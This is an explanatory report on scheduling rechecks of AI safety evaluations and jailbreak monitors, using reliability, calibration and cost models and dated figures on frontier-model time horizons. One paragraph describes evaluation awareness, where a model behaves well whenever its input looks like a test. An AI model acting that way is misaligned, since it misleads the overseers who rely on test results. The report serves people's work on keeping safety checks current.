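A Risk Report can also be slightly out of date when it appears, because Anthropic's July revision lets it describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff could be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. If the next report comes six months later, readers may by then be relying on a seven-month-old description, and the best horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time. The rules on separate analyses reduce this problem for major new models, but they don't cover tests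 that gradually lose validity.

### Fixed dates or triggers?

A fixed date is easy to check. Anthropic's policy gave a number, so the company could report that it was three days late. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to notice a "material" change. Fixed dates also let companies plan their staff and book outside testers. The EU Code's drafters recommended regular reviews of the Code to give companies predictability. A scheduled check can also find slow drift that nobody suspected, which matters because an outdated test usually still produces normal-looking scores.

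Triggers follow the risk more closely than fixed dates. If a company adds powerful tools to a model a week after its six-monthly assessment, a trigger can prompt a new assessment without waiting for the next date. Triggers can also save work when nothing has changed. Anthropic adopted one because it was finding it increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one. It is usually easier to judge that one model is better than another than to judge whether either is close to a dangerous level. In February 2026, Anthropic published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the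 threshold.

A capability trigger needs a working test. If the test is saturated, a company may score two very different models at 98% and conclude that the new one isn't significantly more capable. The trigger then fails to prompt the recheck that would have found the saturation. Compute triggers avoid this problem because a company can measure training compute without testing the model, but they miss improvements made after training.

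Most of the texts therefore combine the two and let whichever comes first decide. NIST similarly doesn't accept a bare "as needed" schedule from laboratories. A simple calculation shows what the calendar adds. Suppose that events that should prompt a recheck happen at random, at a rate of $\lambda$ a month, and that no more than $T$ months may pass without one. The average gap between rechecks is then

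$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

If such an event happens every four months on average and the limit is six months, the average gap is 3.1 months. If staff overlook half of the events, the average gap grows to only 4.2 months with the limit. Without it, the average would be eight months, and nearly half of the gaps would be longer than six. The time limit is most useful when a company is bad at noticing triggers or has reasons not to look for them.

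This protection depends on what the company does when an update is due. The EU Code lets a company skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed. If the company decides this from its own unchanged tests, the schedule no longer protects against faults in those tests. Adding a few new test items or rerunning the tests with a new grader would provide a better basis for the exemption, but the Code doesn't require either.

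### Who maintains the tests?

Companies that run public safety tests depend on somebody to keep the tests up to date, but Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (89%) rely on fixed data. They recommend "risk-sensitive update cycles" for benchmarks, which they rate as a medium effort. In their checklist, they also ask test makers to explain how and when they will add new risks, and suggest an annual review of the risk categories or continuous calibration as examples. The checklist doesn't specify how long a cycle should be for a given level of risk.

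Some test makers already do more. Yu and colleagues cite benchmarks that draw new material from news and forums, and others with human evaluations every two months. They apply their checklist to AIR 2024, a benchmark that bases its risk categories on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. AIR 2024 fully meets 7 of the 37 items, partly meets 15 and doesn't meet the other 15. Its makers plan to update the categories, but have no process for adjusting the test as users' behaviour changes. Tying a test to 24 documents also creates work. If each document were revised every two years, a revision would come out every month on average.

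One author classified all the benchmarks and a second checked the work, and Yu and colleagues describe the counts as indicative trends rather than precise measurements. The review classifies benchmarks by their design, so the 89% may include tests with fixed data that are still maintained through new versions.

The interviews by Li and colleagues help explain why four of the five developers had no plans to update their benchmarks. In general, the developers thought updates took too much time and money for what they would gain. One developer had meant to improve his benchmark over time. He and his colleagues put it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but they never learned whether any company was using it. Without that feedback, he saw little reason to continue. Another needed new data from his field, which was hard to get.

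The developers who worked in industry said they didn't rely on published benchmarks to evaluate safety. They used internal tests, which their teams kept changing in response to user logs, complaints and attempts to break the model. One developer suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly for publicity, and another worried that good scores give a false sense of safety. If these accounts are typical, companies keep their private tests fairly current, but the public tests that outsiders can examine aren't maintained.

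Five interviews are too few to estimate what share of developers don't update their benchmarks. Even if the five had been a random sample, which they weren't, a result of four out of five would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 28% to over 99%. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so makers of cyber or biology tests may behave differently. Li and colleagues also warn that people may describe their work in ways that make them look competent. That would probably lead developers to exaggerate their maintenance, so it doesn't explain why four of them admitted to doing none.

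Li and colleagues want companies and academics to agree on when a benchmark needs an update or should be retired. They suggest saturation, concept shift and a growing gap between the test's items and real use as possible triggers. A developer who doesn't know who uses the benchmark would struggle to detect that gap, so Li and colleagues also propose that bodies such as NIST collect information about how people use benchmarks and pass it to the developers.

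## How would one set a schedule for an AI safety evaluation?

A tester can calculate a due date for each way an evaluation might fail, then recheck the evaluation on the earliest date. The methods come from measurement laboratories and the mathematics of inspecting equipment, and they need data that hardly anyone has collected about AI tests. The four calculations below are therefore illustrations that mix real and invented figures, and a developer should replace the inputs before using any of the intervals.

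### Where the comparison with instruments fails

A laboratory checks a balance against a reference weight whose mass is known far more precisely than the check requires. AI tests have no comparably stable standard. METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Averaging four attempts narrows this to a factor of about 1.6 under the same noise model.

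A partial substitute is to keep an old model, with its tools and settings, and rerun it at every recheck. The model stays the same, so if its score moves by more than chance, something in the test has changed. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than the horizons themselves, because models' results are correlated. But an old model fails most of the hardest tasks, so its scores can't be used to check whether the top of the scale is right.

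Capabilities also change in jumps, while many instruments drift gradually. Cotra gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a tester would have expected about eight hours. Triggers handle such jumps fairly well when they come from a new model, because the developer knows when it will release one. They work less well for sudden gains from outside, such as a better scaffold.

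Laboratories can pool the records of many similar instruments. One of Jackson and Castrup's examples used 7,000 calibrations, whereas the best data on AI tests cover 60 test suites at a single point in time. Pooling dissimilar things can still help when there is little data on each. METR found that fitting its curves with one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than fitting a separate slope for each model. A developer could similarly pool its biology tests, but only if it had dated records of when each one failed.

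Castrup and Johnson's list of the minimum contents of a calibration record is easy to adapt to AI tests. The record would give the test's version, the decision it supports, the date of the check, any fault found before anyone edited the test, the repair, and the test's condition afterwards.

Developers improve their models on tests, and models may recognise the tests, whereas weights placed on a balance don't adapt to it. This difference is the hardest to handle. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter on the theory of reliability, makes the usual assumption that checking a unit doesn't change its failure rate, but it also cites models in which checking hastens failure. Such reliability models suit a private AI test better, because each run on a company's computers gives that company the questions. The test maker can allow for this by counting runs as well as months, much as laboratories count a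 lamp's burning hours. A supply of 1,000 items will last five runs if each run uses 200 new ones.

Frequent rechecking doesn't fix evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, a tester can recheck the items, grader and threshold every week and get the same misleading result each time. Random test dates would stop a developer from preparing for a known date, but a model could still recognise the test by its content. The calculations below don't cover this kind of failure, and the tester needs evidence from real use to detect it.

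### Reliability

For a new test with no history, the simplest approach is to use the record of other tests and assume a constant failure rate. In the survey by Akhtar and colleagues, 42.9% of the suites released in the previous 24 months were saturated. If those suites were 12 months old on average, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1-0.429)}{12} \approx 0.047 \text{ per month}$$

If the target is for 90% to remain unsaturated at the end of the interval, the interval is $-\ln(0.9)/0.047$, or about 2.3 months. This result depends on the assumed average age. An average of 18 months would make the interval 3.4 months.

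A constant saturation rate doesn't fit the survey's older suites, though. At 0.047 a month, about 97% of suites should be saturated after 72 months, but 54.5% of the suites more than 60 months old were saturated.

One explanation is that the survey mixed tests that saturate quickly with tests that last. Suppose 45% of suites fail at a rate of 0.2 a month, so that they last five months on average, and the other 55% fail at 0.003 a month. This fits both groups well:

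| Assumed average age | Constant rate | Mix of fast and slow | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| 72 months | 97% | 56% | 54.5% |

But a rate of 0.003 a month implies an average life of 28 years, which is far too long for an AI test. The survey's bias against old tests that every model has mastered probably explains part of the gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the constant rate were right and the survey had kept every unsaturated old test, about 96% of the saturated old ones would have to be missing. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 tests in developers' reports and ended up with 60 from all sources, so they left out at least two-thirds of the 190, often for reasons unrelated to saturation.

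The schedule depends heavily on the choice of model. With the mix, a new suite needs its first check after about 1.2 months, because nobody knows which kind it is. A suite that is still unsaturated after a year is probably slow, and its next check could wait another year, but that second figure is unreliable because it depends on the implausible 28-year life. An individual test also wears out as AI models approach its level of difficulty, however long it has lasted. The reliability calculation is therefore most useful for setting the first interval, before the test has results of its own.

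### Remaining range

Once the leading models have scores, the tester can estimate how soon they will reach the end of the test's range. For a test that measures time horizons, the interval is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{C}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the best model's horizon, $d$ is the doubling time for horizons, and $C$ is the longest task length at which the test is still reliable. With a horizon of 5 hours, a limit of 16 hours and the doubling time of 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues, the test has about six months left.

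METR's test had roughly these figures when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the formula can be compared with what happened. On 8 May 2026, between five and six months later, METR added its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The match is partly due to hindsight, because the 3.6-month estimate dates from November 2026. In January, METR's estimate for models released since 2023 was 131 days. A tester using that figure would have expected the test to last 7.2 months and been nearly two months late.

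The test also became imprecise well before May. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. With five tasks, the standard error on a success rate of 50% is 22 percentage points. The suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, so a careful tester might set $C$ at eight hours instead. This gives an interval of 2.4 months, which would have been a good choice because when Opus 4.6 arrived after two and a half months, the test could no longer measure that model's horizon with any precision.

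This table shows the interval in months for a frontier horizon of five hours:

| Doubling time | Reliable to 8 hours | Reliable to 16 hours | Reliable to 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months (METR's trend since 2019) | 4.4 | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| 3.6 months | 2.4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 1.9 months | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

The last row assumes progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an acceleration of that size in Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index, though METR was uncertain about the cause. An index score isn't a time horizon, so the row is only a rough guide, but it shows why the tester should re-estimate $d$ at each recheck.

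Doubling the length of the longest reliable tasks extends a test's life by only one doubling time. If the frontier horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a test needs tasks about ten times as long as the current horizon to last a year. If that horizon is 16 hours, those tasks would take a person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Timing four people on one such task would take 640 hours of skilled work.

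Building new tasks also takes time. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones as models improved. The tester should subtract the time needed to build new tasks from the interval. If they take four months to build and the old test has six months left, work has to start within two months.

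The formula uses only the ratio of $C$ to $h$, so an error in the human times that moves both by the same factor would not change the interval. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of this kind, which would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But if only the best model's horizon were 2.3 times as long as estimated, the interval would shrink from 6 months to 1.7.

The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which isn't true of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. If the best model on a test is near the bottom of that range, the test could run out much sooner than the formula predicts.

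A developer can't apply the doubling time for coding to a test in another field, such as persuasion, which needs its own. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

### The cost of checking late

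Checking more often costs money, and checking less often means relying on a failed test for longer. Suppose each recheck costs $c$, tests fail at a rate of $\lambda$ a month, and each month of relying on a failed test costs $L$. If failures are equally likely at any point between two rechecks, a failed test goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The total cost per month is then roughly

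$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{L\lambda T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

*Inspection Policies* gives this formula as an approximation to earlier work by Barlow and others, and notes that it has the same form as the classic rule for how often a business should reorder stock. With a recheck cost of 10, a failure rate of 0.05 a month and a loss of 100 a month, the formula gives a best interval of two months. The chapter's exact equation gives 1.97 months, so the approximation is good enough.

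The costs can be in any unit. If one unit is $10,000, a recheck costs $100,000 and a month of relying on a failed test costs $1 million. The monthly costs at different intervals are:

| Interval | Rechecks | Undetected failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 months | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 months | 3.3 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 15.0 | 16.7 |
| 12 months | 0.8 | 30.0 | 30.8 |

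The approximation somewhat overstates the cost of longer intervals, because it lets a test fail again after it has already failed. The total cost changes little near the best interval, so that interval doesn't need to be calculated to the day. Doubling or halving it raises the total by only 25%.

The loss $L$ is the hardest input to estimate. Castrup and Johnson wrote in 1994 that, until the US Navy's cost model and similar tools appeared, it was virtually impossible to estimate the cost of too long an interval. An AI developer would have to estimate the chance that a failed test lets a dangerous model through, and the harm the model would then do. Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. If one puts $L$ at 10 and another at 1,000, the best interval is 6.3 months for the first and 19 days for the second.

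The formula can be more useful in reverse, to find the value of $L$ that a company's schedule implies. A company that rechecks a test once a year, with the same recheck cost and failure rate, is acting as if $L$ were about 2.8. This treats the loss from relying on a failed safety test for a month as less than a third of the cost of a recheck. Few companies would defend that figure for a test of dangerous capabilities, so those that recheck yearly should either recheck more often or explain why their tests fail less often than assumed.

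Sometimes a developer needs to know the chance that a test has already failed by the time it is needed. *Inspection Policies* analyzes a similar problem for an emergency generator, which can fail unnoticed between checks and then be unavailable during a power cut. With the failure rate above and a check every two months, the generator has about a 5% chance of being out of order when the power fails. Lowering that to 1% would require a check every 12 days. Unlike the generator's owner, a developer chooses its release dates, so it can recheck the test just before each one. The calendar interval then matters mainly for models already in use.

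Rechecks can also miss faults. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the general problem for inspections that take time and can miss a failure. In the simple model above, if each recheck finds a failed test with probability $q$, the failure lasts on average

$$T\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $q$, the chance that a recheck finds an existing fault, is one half, failures last three times as long as they would with perfect rechecks at the same interval, and the best interval drops from 2 months to about 1.2. This calculation assumes that each recheck has an independent chance of finding the fault. Rerunning the same leaked test items doesn't meet that assumption, because it won't reveal the leak no matter how often the tester does it.

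For tests that wear out, the interval between checks should shrink as they age. In an example from *Inspection Policies* where the failure rate rises in proportion to age, the first check is best made after about 206 units of time, and the next three after another 102, 85 and 75. A tester can get a similar effect by updating the failure rate $\lambda$ as the test ages. If the rate in the earlier example rises from 0.05 to 0.2 a month, the interval falls from two months to one.

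### What a check set can detect

Between full rechecks, a small check set can show whether something has gone wrong. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests. A common rule on control charts is to raise an alarm when a result falls more than three standard errors below the expected value:

$$0.95 - 3\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{n}}$$

With 200 requests, the limit is 90.4%. If the true refusal rate falls to 92%, the number of requests the model fails to refuse rises by 60%, but each check has only about an 18% chance of detecting the drop. With 2,000 requests, the limit is 93.5%, and a check would almost certainly detect a fall to 92%.

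A tester who can't run 2,000 requests a week can run 200 a week and combine ten weeks of results. This gives the same limit, but the full results take ten weeks. Each weekly check is still good at catching large failures, such as a faulty update that halves the refusal rate.

There is also an upper limit, which is 99.6% for 200 requests, so only a perfect score exceeds it. A perfect score may mean the model has become safer or the requests have leaked. The tester can find out which by trying new requests of the same kind.

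These limits assume that each check uses newly drawn requests. Testers normally reuse the same requests, so chance in choosing them doesn't affect the comparison between checks. If an unchanged model always refuses between 189 and 191 of the same 200 requests, a drop to 184 is worth investigating even though it is well above the alarm limit. The drop shows a change on those 200 requests, and the tester would need new ones to find out whether the change extends to other requests.

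### A schedule for one test suite and one monitor

Suppose a company uses a test of software skills to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, and a monitor to catch jailbreaks after release. For the test, the calculations above gave 2.3 months for reliability, 6 months for remaining range and 2 months for cost, so the next full recheck is due within 2 months.

The monitor has no comparable failure records, but the company can use the record of another monitor. If the company's monitor has a miss rate that rises linearly, as fast as it did for Piet and colleagues' fixed detector, it will pass a tolerance of 1% after about six weeks. For the cost calculation, suppose a recheck costs 1 unit, the monitor fails at a rate of 0.1 a month, and each month of relying on a failed monitor costs 20 units. The best interval is then one month. This is shorter than six weeks, so the company would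 schedule the recheck after one month.

| | Test suite | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 2.3 months | No records |
| Remaining range, or drift | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Cost | 2 months | 1 month |
| Full recheck at least every | 2 months | 1 month |
| Check set | 200 items a week, run on an old reference model | 200 labelled messages a week |
| Triggers | New model, grader or scaffold; leaked items | Update to the model or the policy; new kind of attack |

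A full recheck every two months shows whether the test suite still works, while the range calculation sets the six-month deadline for having longer tasks ready. The company also needs a trigger for preparing those tasks sooner, because the horizon can jump. It grew 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If the best model's horizon passes 6.7 hours, another jump of that size would take the next model beyond 16 hours, so the new tasks should be ready before that model arrives.

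After a trigger prompts a full recheck, the next due date is counted from that recheck. If the company checks the monitor and the test suite on 1 March, the monitor's next check is due by 1 April and the test suite's by 1 May. If it releases a new model on 20 March, it rechecks both before the release, and the new due dates are about 20 April and 20 May.

This schedule takes a lot of work. If triggers occur randomly, on average every two months, and the calendar limit is also two months, the company will recheck the test suite about 9.5 times a year. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. If each recheck took as long, rechecks would occupy staff for between 9 and 19 weeks a year. Automation may lower the cost of running tests, but people still have to write the new material. A company that can't keep up should apply safeguards earlier or stop relying on the test.

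A run of good results can be weak evidence for lengthening the interval. Eight rechecks without a failure, two months apart, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.19 a month, nearly four times the rate assumed here. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.05 a month, a company would need 60 months without a failure. Ten companies with similar tests could collect that much evidence in six months if they shared their records.

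Readers of an evaluation result should be able to see whether it is still current. The 2007 guidelines from ILAC and OIML quote an international standard under which laboratories label their equipment, where practicable, with the date of the last calibration and the date or "expiration criteria" for the next. A company could print the same information beside each result in its system cards. For the test suite above, the label would give the date of the last recheck, the two-month limit and the triggers.

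### Reopening past decisions

The company should write a rule in advance for which earlier decisions to review if a recheck finds a fault, because afterwards it will have commercial reasons to conclude that its old releases were fine. Akhtar and colleagues similarly advise test makers to set out, when they design a test, the conditions for revising or retiring it.

As in a measurement laboratory, the rule should cover every decision made since the last check that could have detected the fault. If the weekly check uses 200 requests, a clean result last week is strong evidence that refusals hadn't collapsed, but little evidence that the refusal rate hadn't fallen from 95% to 92%.

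The company can then set aside the decisions that the fault couldn't have changed. Suppose a biology test has a threshold of 31%, and a model has to score 27% or less for the company to be confident that it is below the threshold. Three releases have passed since the last good recheck, with scores of 12%, 20% and 24%. The company now finds that the grader was rejecting some correct answers, which lowered every score by about five points. The corrected scores are roughly 17%, 25% and 29%, so the first two decisions stand, but the company has to reopen the third. If it kept the models' answers, it can regrade them to get exact scores without running the models again.

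The rule also has to cover what happens to the third model until it is retested. The company could add the safeguards it would have required for a failing score, and remove them if the model passes a valid test. It should also set a deadline for the new test, since otherwise a model could stay in use for months based on a result the company knows is wrong. If a model's weights will be published, the recheck has to come before the release, because reopening the decision later would change very little.
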